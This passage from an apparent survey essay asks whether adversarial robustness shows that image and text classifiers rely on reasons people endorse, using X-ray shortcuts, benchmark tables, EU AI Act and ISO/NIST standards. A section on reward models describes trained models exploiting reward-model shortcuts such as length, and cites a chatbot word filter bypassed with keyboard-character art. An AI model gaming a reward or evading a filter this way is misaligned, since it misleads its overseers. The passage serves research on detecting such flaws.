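The proof relies on the attack making the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The strong feature conflicts with the weak ones in 5% of unaltered cases, where the weak ones are right, and in 95% of attacked cases, where the strong one is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of conflict, so any rule that gets one kind right gets the other wrong. Misclassifying a share b of the conflicts in unaltered data adds 0.05b to its standard error and 0.95b to its robust accuracy, which is 19 times as much. Cases without conflict add less to robust accuracy than to standard error, so robust accuracy is at most 19 times the standard error. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

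Tsipras and colleagues also prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier at this budget gives the weak features no weight. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.1 on average to the score for the correct label, but lets the attacker subtract 0.2. As a rough rule, a robust linear classifier can use a feature only if its average correlation with the label is at least ε. That threshold depends on the attacker's budget, not on what the feature means.

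### The same model as an X-ray

The mathematics does not specify what the features represent. For example (this one is not from Tsipras and colleagues), suppose the label is whether a patient has pneumonia, and the weak features are 1,600 faint signs of disease spread across the lungs. The strong feature is a tag that shows which of two hospitals took the X-ray. The hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, but 95% of the patients at one have pneumonia, compared with 5% at the other.

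Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies mainly on the lungs, while robust training produces one that relies on the tag. The table shows how the two classifiers perform at the original hospitals, at a new hospital where the tag carries no information, and at one where its meaning is reversed. In each case, half the patients have pneumonia, and the attacks have an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

| Source of the X-rays | Tag classifier | Tag classifier, attacked | Lung classifier | Lung classifier, attacked |
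|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospitals | 95% | 95% | 99.997% | 0.003% |
| Tag uninformative | 50% | 50% | 99.997% | 0.003% |
| Tag reversed | 5% | 5% | 99.997% | 0.003% |

An auditor who tested robustness on X-rays from the original hospitals would approve the tag classifier and reject the one that relies on the lungs. The tag classifier is just as stable at the reversed hospital, but there its stability keeps most of its answers wrong. If random noise flipped one in ten of its answers there, its accuracy would rise from 5% to 14%. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that when accuracy is below one half, more robustness means lower accuracy on perturbed inputs.

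The preference for the tag also depends on the norm. In ℓ2, an attacker can reverse the tag with a change just over 1, whereas a typical X-ray is 4 away from the point where the lung classifier changes its answer. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, the tag classifier's accuracy is therefore 0% and the lung classifier's is Φ(2), or 97.7%. But the problem returns if the tag's values are ±10 instead of ±1, even though the tag still has no medical significance. At an ℓ2 budget of 6, the tag classifier is then back at 95% and the lung classifier is down to 2.3%.

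The tag classifier shows that robustness isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that robust training usually prefers shortcuts. One could easily construct a case with a large endorsed feature and a faint shortcut. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a more symmetrical model with one core and one spurious feature, both normally distributed. They fit a classifier, perturb the training data against it, and fit a second classifier to the result. When the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the label, ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on it in a broad range of cases, but when the correlation was extreme, they did so only if the core feature was the easier one to separate into two classes. The perturbations can therefore reduce or increase reliance on the spurious feature, depending on properties of the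 data that a robustness score doesn't measure. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that robust accuracy on real images was higher when an added colour or lighting cue predicted the label more strongly.

### Hospital cues in real X-rays

The pneumonia detector with the metal token, which Bell and Wang discuss, comes from a study of 158,323 chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with others from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals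 reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays.

Zech and colleagues did not test adversarial robustness, and a robust network might be unable to use some of these hospital cues. Most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, possibly because of subtle differences in processing or compression. A more obvious cue came from the scanners in Mount Sinai's emergency department, which stored X-rays with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. A network separated these from inpatient X-rays without error. Pneumonia was less common among emergency patients (32.8%) than among inpatients (41.1%). Inverting an X-ray changes it far more than any standard perturbation budget allows, so a robust network could still use this cue.

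### Better data and a better perturbation set

A defender of robustness can reply that the tag example is unfair, because the training data misrepresent how the tag relates to the disease and the attacker is allowed to erase the signs a doctor would look for. With accurate data and a sensible perturbation set, the example would no longer show that a robust feature can be a shortcut.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, support the second complaint. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training pictures of different classes, and in CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They also prove that if examples from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not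 inherent in such data. But the classifier in their proof assigns each input to the class with the nearest member in pixel distance. If the data contain no cows on sand, it may well call a cow on a beach a camel. Removing the trade-off can even make a shortcut more attractive. If the tag matched the disease in every training X-ray, a classifier that used only the tag would have 100% standard and robust accuracy.

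Good evidence supports the complaint about data. Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC was 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.641 on X-rays from Indiana. Setting the rate to 5% at both hospitals nearly eliminated the gap, with AUCs of 0.739 and 0.732.

Balancing the data does not help robust training in the Tsipras model, however. If the tag matches the disease only half the time, it is no longer a shortcut, but with the same perturbation budget, the factor of 19 in the theorem becomes 1, and robust accuracy can't exceed the standard error rate. It can't exceed standard accuracy either, so it is never above 50%. The best robust model therefore does no better than a constant classifier, which ignores the X-ray.

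Some shortcuts are also present in accurate data. Zech and colleagues warn that a detector for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, may learn to recognise the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat it. The tubes accompany the condition at every hospital, but a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department doesn't have one yet.

Developers can break such links by editing the pictures, if they know which links to break. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one finding at a time, such as a lung mass, to real chest X-rays. Existing models then often raised their estimates for unrelated findings as well. Training on a mixture of real and edited X-rays largely corrected this and improved AUC by 3 to 19% in internal tests. But each edited X-ray gained only one finding, so the new model learned another, weaker shortcut and tended to underestimate a finding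 when another was present.

Changing the perturbation set solves the problem in the tag example. If the attacker can set the tag to anything but can change each sign of disease by at most 0.05, the tag classifier scores 0% under attack, while the lung classifier scores Φ(0.05 / 0.025) = Φ(2), or 97.7%. Robust training would therefore favour the lungs. But to choose that set, someone had to know already that the tag is irrelevant and the faint signs matter. Robust training then enforces a judgement about reasons that people made beforehand, and this example doesn't show how far they can make that judgement for real tasks.

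*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) takes this approach to its limit by judging robustness against an oracle, a classifier whose judgements count as correct. The oracle determines which features are relevant, which a pixel budget does not do. Under this definition, a classifier that uses any feature the oracle does not need is not "strong-robust", so the tag classifier would fail.

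## The view that good reasons can be fragile

In the X-ray example, robust training discarded 1,600 faint signs of disease and kept a hospital tag. This suggests that robustness isn't enough to show that a model relies on reasons people would endorse, and isn't necessary either, because a small change can erase something a doctor would rightly rely on.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) makes the philosophical case for keeping fragile features. He argues that some features people can't perceive may be real and useful, while others are by-products of how networks process their input, and that researchers need a theory for telling them apart. Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to people, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define it only by what small changes can do to the feature. A radiologist can see a hairline fracture that would disappear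 if a few pixels changed slightly, so a reason can be fragile even when people can perceive it.

### Signal, noise and artefact

Many researchers first thought adversarial examples arose because networks had memorised chance patterns in their training pictures. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with mislabelled data count against this, since chance patterns wouldn't help a network classify new photographs. Buckner accepts that at least some of the features people can't see carry real information, and asks whether science should rely on them.

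Buckner compares the question to philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Something is grue if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, yet only the first seems safe to extend to future emeralds. W. V. Quine answered that evolution made people notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives people a practical reason to start from familiar features, but no reason to think that unfamiliar ones would fail. Evolution didn't prepare anyone to predict how proteins fold. If a network's features allow better prediction and control in that area, Buckner thinks a pragmatic follower of Quine should be willing to use them.

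Artefacts can also predict successfully, so successful prediction doesn't settle the matter. An artefact is a pattern introduced by the method of observing or processing. A lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light source is, but its appearance also depends on the lens. Buckner also describes a forest on his cycling route in Germany that reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged arc across the field of vision, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. He had no auras anywhere else in the country, so an aura there perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but it was not a feature of the forest. The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is similar. When engineers approximate a sudden jump by adding up a finite number of smooth waves, the sum overshoots. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

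A network's fragile features could be like the overshoot, or like the colours that many birds see and people don't. These birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, so plumage that looks dull to a person may be striking to a potential mate. A biologist who explained a bird's choice of mate by those colours would be giving a good reason.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell the cases apart. The first is to sort fragile features into kinds and trace each kind to its cause. Researchers traced the checkerboard patterns in early AI-generated pictures to the step size of one operation in the generator, and reduced them by changing that operation. The second is triangulation, or training many different kinds of model on the same data. A feature that appears in many of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one, although researchers first need some idea of which design choices to vary.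 The third is intervention. If a network's features helped chemists produce a chosen protein fold, that would be strong evidence that the features are real.

Tracing causes and triangulation can expose artefacts, but not every shortcut. The hospital tag really is in the X-ray, so any network could find it. Intervention does better. Changing the tag doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia, so the test rules it out. Taken literally, however, the same test also rules out the faint signs in the lungs, because erasing them from the image doesn't cure the patient. Those signs are effects of the disease, and doctors accept effects as reasons. Buckner concedes that requiring causal control may be too strict for some sciences. For a diagnosis, it would make more sense to check whether the feature changes when the disease does. When a patient recovers, the signs in the lungs fade and the tag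 stays the same.

### A faint signal that scientists accept

Buckner's main scientific example is protein folding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first international competition. He speculates that such success may depend on complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain, much like the fragile features of image classifiers.

Astronomy offers a firmer example of a good reason that is fragile. Buckner mentions that deep learning has detected new planets around distant stars. The evidence for such planets is often a slight dimming of the star when the planet passes in front of it. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, so an Earth-sized planet dims a Sun-sized star by about 1/109², or 0.008%. An attacker who could alter the brightness measurements by even 0.1% could erase this dimming, or create it where there is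 no planet. No training method would help against this attacker, because the altered data could be identical for a star with such a planet and a star without one.

Astronomers still accept the dip in a star's brightness as a reason to infer a planet, because they know how a planet causes it and can check that it recurs with each orbit. Changes chosen by an attacker might not cancel out over several orbits, as random measurement errors partly do, but astronomers have little cause to worry about an attacker. Requiring robustness here would mean discarding the only evidence of a planet in the data to protect against an unlikely threat.

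### What robustness costs in accuracy

Recognising animals and vehicles in photographs rarely depends on signals this faint, yet robust models lose accuracy on that task too. The table shows leading models and some standard ones for comparison. The CIFAR-10 figures come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. The ImageNet figures for the leader and the median standard model come from Bunzel. The other two come from Reznik and colleagues, who checked them on a random sample of 1,000 pictures. WideResNet, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are network designs, and the numbers after "WideResNet" are the network's depth and width.

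| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust WideResNet-94-16 (leader) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The leader with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Median standard model | 82.6% | – |
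| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust Swin-L with MeanSparse (leader) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

MeanSparse is an operation that developers add to a network after adversarial training. Bunzel counts only AutoAttack results, so he ranks the CIFAR-10 model with MeanSparse first, at 75.28% robust accuracy. A stronger attack lowered that figure to 73.10%, which puts the model in second place. The top ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy of 62.12% may be too high as well.

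On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy from robust training now looks small. The two WideResNet-28-10 networks differ by only 2.6 points on unaltered pictures. This comparison somewhat understates the loss, because the robust network was trained on 20 million extra synthetic pictures and Bunzel lists a higher standard accuracy, 96.0%, for the same design. When he compares robust models only with standard models of exactly the same design, he finds larger mean losses: 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of tiny pictures instead of ten. Older models increase these average losses. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on unaltered pictures, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, compared with 91.0% for the best standard model.

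These figures don't show which features the robust models gave up. On a test set where most cows stand on grass, a network would lose accuracy whether it stopped using the grass or the texture of the cow's coat to recognise cows. The losses are evidence that robust training discards predictive features, but people might have endorsed all, some or none of them.

### Is the cost inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues prove that some tasks force a choice between accuracy and robustness, but their proof assumes a budget as large as the gap between the two class averages on each weak feature. Yang and colleagues reply that classifying photographs isn't such a task, because the classes are widely separated in CIFAR-10 and other datasets. Once a few duplicate and very noisy pictures are left out, the smallest distance between pictures of different classes is three times the usual budget for SVHN, a set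 of photographed house numbers, and 36 times for Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack, the figures were 93.5% and 43.5%, so much of the resistance it had learned on the training pictures didn't carry over to new ones. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With one robust training method, this raised accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered pictures and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. Since both could improve together, at least part of the earlier loss was avoidable.

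*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows, in a theorem named "No Free Robustness", that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't guarantee that a learner can find it from data. The paper describes a family of tasks in which the sign of one input value always gives the correct label, so a simple learner reaches 100% accuracy on new data. Every task in the family also has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured therefore doesn't establish how much data or what kind of training a robust network would need.

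Later work has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the best robust classifier for a two-class task with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on unaltered inputs. They prove that the distance between the two is at most proportional to the attack budget ε when the Bayes classifier is regular enough, and to √ε otherwise. In the second case, cutting the budget to a quarter halves the bound. The result requires a class of models rich enough to draw very complicated boundaries. It also limits only how far the boundary moves, and a small move can cause many errors if many examples lie close to the boundary. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a training method that raises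 accuracy on both unaltered and attacked inputs. It also describes an earlier approach, "friendly" adversarial training, which uses the mildest attacks that work instead of the worst ones.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that scale alone won't remove the problem. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size, data quantity and data quality. The formulas guided the training of the model that currently leads in CIFAR-10 robustness. They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then in use.

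To find out why robust accuracy should level off, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three team members and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. The three people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals. If they had classified every other attacked picture correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning that too few of the four participants could recognise the original class. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

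Three colleagues are a small sample, and tiny CIFAR-10 pictures are easier to spoil than large photographs. The estimate of human performance may also be too high, since the attacks targeted the network rather than the participants. Even so, this is the best evidence that endorsed reasons can be fragile at the budgets researchers use. The participants presumably relied on the shapes and colours that people normally use to recognise a horse, and a change of eight brightness levels sometimes removed them. A model that kept answering "horse" for those pictures would score higher on the benchmark, but it would have to rely on something other than a visible horse.

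This is compatible with the finding that classes in CIFAR-10 are far apart, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between photographs in the data set, which doesn't include the attacked pictures. No photograph of a deer in the data set lies within the budget of a given photograph of a horse, but an altered picture that people would call a deer may. The perfectly robust classifier in their proof would still label that picture a horse. For ordinary photographs, then, much of the loss of accuracy is probably a fault of current training, while part of the shortfall under attack comes from requiring an answer that people would no longer give. For the dip in starlight that reveals a planet, the loss is inherent at any budget large enough to hide the dip.

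### Are more human-like models more robust?

If people's own reasons can be fragile, a model that resembles people need not be robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* tested whether resemblance and robustness are related across 144 image classifiers from BrainScore, a library that scores how closely a model matches biological vision. Of the library's 240 models, the researchers excluded 89 that were incompatible with ImageNet or with the robustness tests. They also excluded seven whose first stage imitates the primate visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. Earlier reports that these seven were unusually robust may therefore have overestimated their robustness.

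Each remaining model had scores on 105 benchmarks of three types. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with brain recordings, behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and engineering ones measure accuracy on distorted or unusual pictures. The researchers attacked the models with AutoAttack at three very small budgets, chosen so that the models' accuracies would differ instead of all falling to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each type's average score explains.

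| Benchmarks | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At the largest budget, 1/255, none of the three relationships is statistically significant. How closely a model's answers match people's is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will resist an attack of that size, even though that is only a quarter of the standard ImageNet budget.

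Individual benchmarks were more closely associated with robustness than the averages were, but not all in the same direction. At the largest budget, the neural benchmark with the strongest association compares responses to natural textures in V2, an early visual area. Among the engineering benchmarks, the strongest associations were for tests that show objects with conflicting shape and texture and give the model credit for classifying them by shape. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets, so models that scored as more human-like on them tended to be less robust.

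The researchers also mapped the models by their benchmark scores. The robust ones formed a tight cluster, while the fragile ones were scattered widely. The researchers infer that training models to do well on the right benchmarks could make them more robust. The correlations don't establish that, because the 144 models include adversarially trained ones, and adversarial training may produce both the robustness and the preference for shape. But because the fragile models' scores vary so widely, an auditor can learn little about how human-like a model's vision is from a failed robustness test.

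## The view that robustness is one audit requirement among several

An auditor can require robustness without taking it as proof of good reasons. The auditor would reject any model that fails the test, but a model that passes would still have to meet every other requirement. The hospital tag example doesn't count against this view, because it shows only that a robust model can rely on a shortcut. A bigger problem is that good reasons can be fragile. An auditor who required robustness everywhere would reject a planet detector for relying on a faint dip in starlight. A sensible auditor would therefore require it only where someone might tamper with the input or where small accidental changes are common. They would reject a fragile model there because it is unsafe to use, whatever its reasons are.

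### What a robustness test adds

Robustness is easier to measure than endorsement. Two teams that test the same model with the same perturbation set, attacks and images should get nearly the same robust accuracy. To decide whether a model relies on reasons people endorse, auditors have to judge each feature separately. Their judgements can depend on how the question is worded, as Singla and Feizi found when their crowd workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious.

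The test also has a clear failure condition. If an attack produces an allowed change that switches the model's label from "stop sign" to "speed limit", the model has failed on that picture, and anyone who can run the model can confirm it. A complaint that the model "looks at the wrong things" is much easier for a developer to dispute.

Robustness tests can also expose features that people cannot see or name, such as the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned from mislabelled pictures. Few other tests work on such features, and using them would raise a network's score on an accuracy test. An attack can reveal them if they are brittle.

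### What the law requires

The main legal requirement, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their lifetime.

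The article's paragraph on cybersecurity lists adversarial examples along with other attacks, such as tampering with the training data. Providers must take measures against these attacks "where appropriate". The paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and gives backup systems as one solution. Neither paragraph sets a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, and the article doesn't require providers to find out which features a system uses.

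Article 15 may still limit shortcuts indirectly. A pneumonia detector that relies on a hospital tag could meet any requirement about adversarial examples but lose accuracy at a new hospital, which might breach the duty to perform consistently. But the errors would be what breached the duty, so if the tag kept predicting the disease, the article would give no ground for objecting to the detector's reliance on it.

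That leaves a gap between the article and one of the law's stated purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview justifies regulation partly on the grounds that it is hard to find out why an AI system made a decision, and therefore hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. Stable output doesn't address this concern about the system's reasons.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the law, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed them partly because technical standards were late. A provider that follows the EU's "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. The German standards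 body DIN lists the European robustness standard as a project that began in August 2026.

Providers therefore have little guidance on what level of robustness is appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes a repository of assessment methods that providers can add to, since fixed standards go out of date. Such a repository could include tests for shortcuts as well as for attacks, if its managers chose to accept them.

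### What the technical standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the 24029 series of voluntary standards on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, on mathematical proof, defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change (ISO/IEC, 2023). For example, a network that recognises a car might be required to still recognise it after any rotation of up to five degrees. A formal check ends in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A proof covers only the picture that was checked.

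Part 2 also covers more than stability. It defines relevance, a ranking of inputs by how much each affects the output, and includes a step for identifying the features a network recognises. Both bear on a model's reasons. A relevance ranking might show that the pneumonia detector depends mostly on the corner of the X-ray that contains the tag. A doctor would still have to judge whether that corner should matter, because the definition of relevance doesn't cover this.

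In a draft of part 3, on statistical tests, ISO/IEC (2025) require developers to specify the perturbations that a network should withstand, justify the choice and set thresholds for its performance. They say that measuring performance with and without a given feature "is different from robustness". Comparing a classifier's accuracy on cows with and without grass, an obvious way to detect that shortcut, would therefore not normally be part of a robustness test. A developer could still test the classifier on cows on beaches, since the draft covers unusual inputs and inputs from outside the intended setting, such as Austrian German for a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany. ISO/IEC have closed the vote on the draft but still list it as under development.

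*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, so it doesn't cover a detector that fails because a new hospital uses different tags. It suggests in passing that adversarial examples may exist because models rely on features "not aligned with human perception", and that adversarial training produces models with "more semantic meaning". The second remark resembles Tsipras and colleagues' comparative claim, but the report doesn't go on to recommend checking what a model relies on.

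Vassilev and colleagues give a practical argument for auditing several properties together. A system optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair, and it may be impossible to maximise all three at once. If auditors tested each property on a different version of the model, each version could pass its test even though none met all the requirements.

### Text classifiers and reward models

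Some of the models that matter most for AI alignment judge text. For example, a classifier might flag dishonest answers. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the second model learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, training rewards the second model for padding. This training is in effect a search for weaknesses in the reward model, and the search isn't limited to small changes to an answer.

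A text classifier can learn the wrong feature from its training data. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish computer code from ordinary prose, but all the code examples were in Spanish and all the prose was in English. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the passages by language, labeling the Spanish prose as code and the English code as prose.

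The researchers repeated the test with pairs drawn from 37 features, including formality, medical subject matter and lying. They gave each feature a single strength score, and these scores predicted which feature a fine-tuned model would follow in 92.4% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. A larger model gave these safety features more weight, especially harmfulness. In a smaller set of tests, reward models followed the same ranking when an answer's quality was correlated with its style. Language models wrote and labelled most of the passages, so the exact ranking may not carry over to natural text.

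None of this involved adversarial training, but it shows why resistance to small edits would be a weak safeguard. Swapping a few words for synonyms leaves a Spanish passage in Spanish, so a classifier could withstand every such edit and still ignore whether the passage contains code. Adding translations to the perturbation set would expose the problem, but the developer would have to suspect the shortcut first, as with the hospital tag. The size of an edit to text is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a chatbot that blocks a forbidden word fails to block the same word drawn with keyboard characters, which has the same meaning but completely different text.

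The most direct attempt at robust training for reward models is *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). Its method, Adv-RM, searches for low-quality answers that leading reward models score highly, then adds them to the reward model's training data. This made later training with the reward model more stable and improved its results, but took about three times the usual compute. Those gains don't show which shortcuts the reward model stopped using. The search also relies on a group of reward models and can miss a bad answer if all of them rate it highly. Shortcuts that come from shared training data are likely to cause this kind of common error. For example, if every model in the group has learned that long answers are better, the search can miss a bad answer that they all overrate for its length.

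*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares answer lengths in two matched training runs. Its reward model learns to tell experts' answers from those of the model being trained. The researchers froze the reward model in one run and kept updating it in the other as the trained model's answers changed. The table gives the average answer length in tokens (words or pieces of words) over the first and last 50 training steps.

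| Reward model | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 574 | 1,480 | +158% |
| Updated during training | 553 | 648 | +17% |

Under the frozen reward, answers also moved further from the experts' answers in length. Updating the reward model resembles adversarial training because the reward model keeps learning from the latest answers optimised to score well under it. Updating largely stopped the growth in length, but the paper points out that reward and length can remain somewhat correlated, because matching the experts doesn't require making length irrelevant. If experts tend to write 600 tokens, a reward model can penalise 1,500-token answers for their length alone. The trained model's answers then look reasonable even though the reward model still uses length as a shortcut.

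*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests the reward model itself. The researchers took 300 pairs of answers from RewardBench2, a test set for reward models, and compared scores for rewritten versions that differed in length but not in content. They report that length did not affect their models' scores and that the models were more sensitive to whether an answer stayed on topic. This is better evidence about reasons than the length of a trained model's answers. However, the improvement came from a penalty added during training, not from training against attacks.

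The word "robust" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents reducing reliance on length and style as a way to make reward models more robust. If "robust" means free of such shortcuts, a robust reward model lacks them by definition. If it means resistant to attack, these results are weak evidence that robustness removes reliance on length, and no evidence that it removes reliance on formatting or language.

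### Does a pass invite too much trust?

The main objection to a robustness requirement is that people will read more into a pass than it supports. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for audit, of which 400 rely on endorsed reasons, 300 on brittle patterns that people can't see and 300 on visible shortcuts such as grass. A robustness test passes 80% of the first and third groups but only 10% of the second. A further test for visible shortcuts passes 80% of the first two groups and 10% of the third. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

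| Models that rely on | Submitted | Pass robustness test | Pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed reasons | 400 | 320 | 256 |
| Invisible patterns | 300 | 30 | 24 |
| Visible shortcuts | 300 | 240 | 24 |
| Share with endorsed reasons | 40% | 54% | 84% |

The robustness test is useful because it raises the share of models with endorsed reasons from 40% to 54% among those that pass. But it also raises the share that rely on visible shortcuts, from 30% to 41%, because it removes only a fifth of those models and half of all the others. A pass is therefore no reason for an auditor to look less carefully for visible shortcuts.

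Passing a robustness test can also create false confidence about security. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector was uncertain about. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than calculated pixel changes. A detector could pass a standard test that allows only small pixel changes and still be vulnerable to these tricks.

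Auditors can reply that this is a reason to report the result properly rather than drop the test. A report can name the perturbation set, the budget and the attacks, and state that a pass doesn't relax any other requirement. Vassilev and colleagues defend adversarial testing on similarly modest grounds. They argue that it can block many forms of attack and make the rest harder, but that organisations may need other safeguards when the stakes are high. The reply is convincing if the audit includes a test for visible shortcuts. Article 15 doesn't explicitly require one, so auditors who rely on the legal text alone could approve the 240 models in the table that pass by using grass.

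## Do robust networks rely on watermarks, nearby objects and texture?

Robust networks use visible features that people reject. The most direct evidence comes from two teams that had people judge the features of adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Both teams chose robust networks because people can recognise their features. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that, with a standard network, one step of their method would have produced only meaningless noise.

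### Judging a robust network's features

Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50, a common network design, that had been adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The layer just before its class scores has 2,048 neurons, each of which produces one number per picture, and every class score is a weighted sum of those numbers. To find which neurons matter for a class, they averaged each neuron's value over the training pictures that the network assigned to that class, then multiplied the average by the neuron's weight in the class score. The result is the neuron's average contribution to the score.

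Singla and Feizi kept the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 features. For each feature, crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the pictures altered to activate the neuron even more. Five workers then said whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 features (14%), most of the workers placed the region outside the main object, and Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious. The spurious features came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

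The method ranks neurons by how much they add to the class score, so the network uses the 160 features rather than only detecting them. Singla and Feizi picked classes on which a standard or a robust network did especially well or badly, so the 14% is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole. Spurious features were also more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked features than among the top three, so a longer list per class would probably have included more of them. Heatmaps also can't reveal a feature with no particular location, such as a person's gender.

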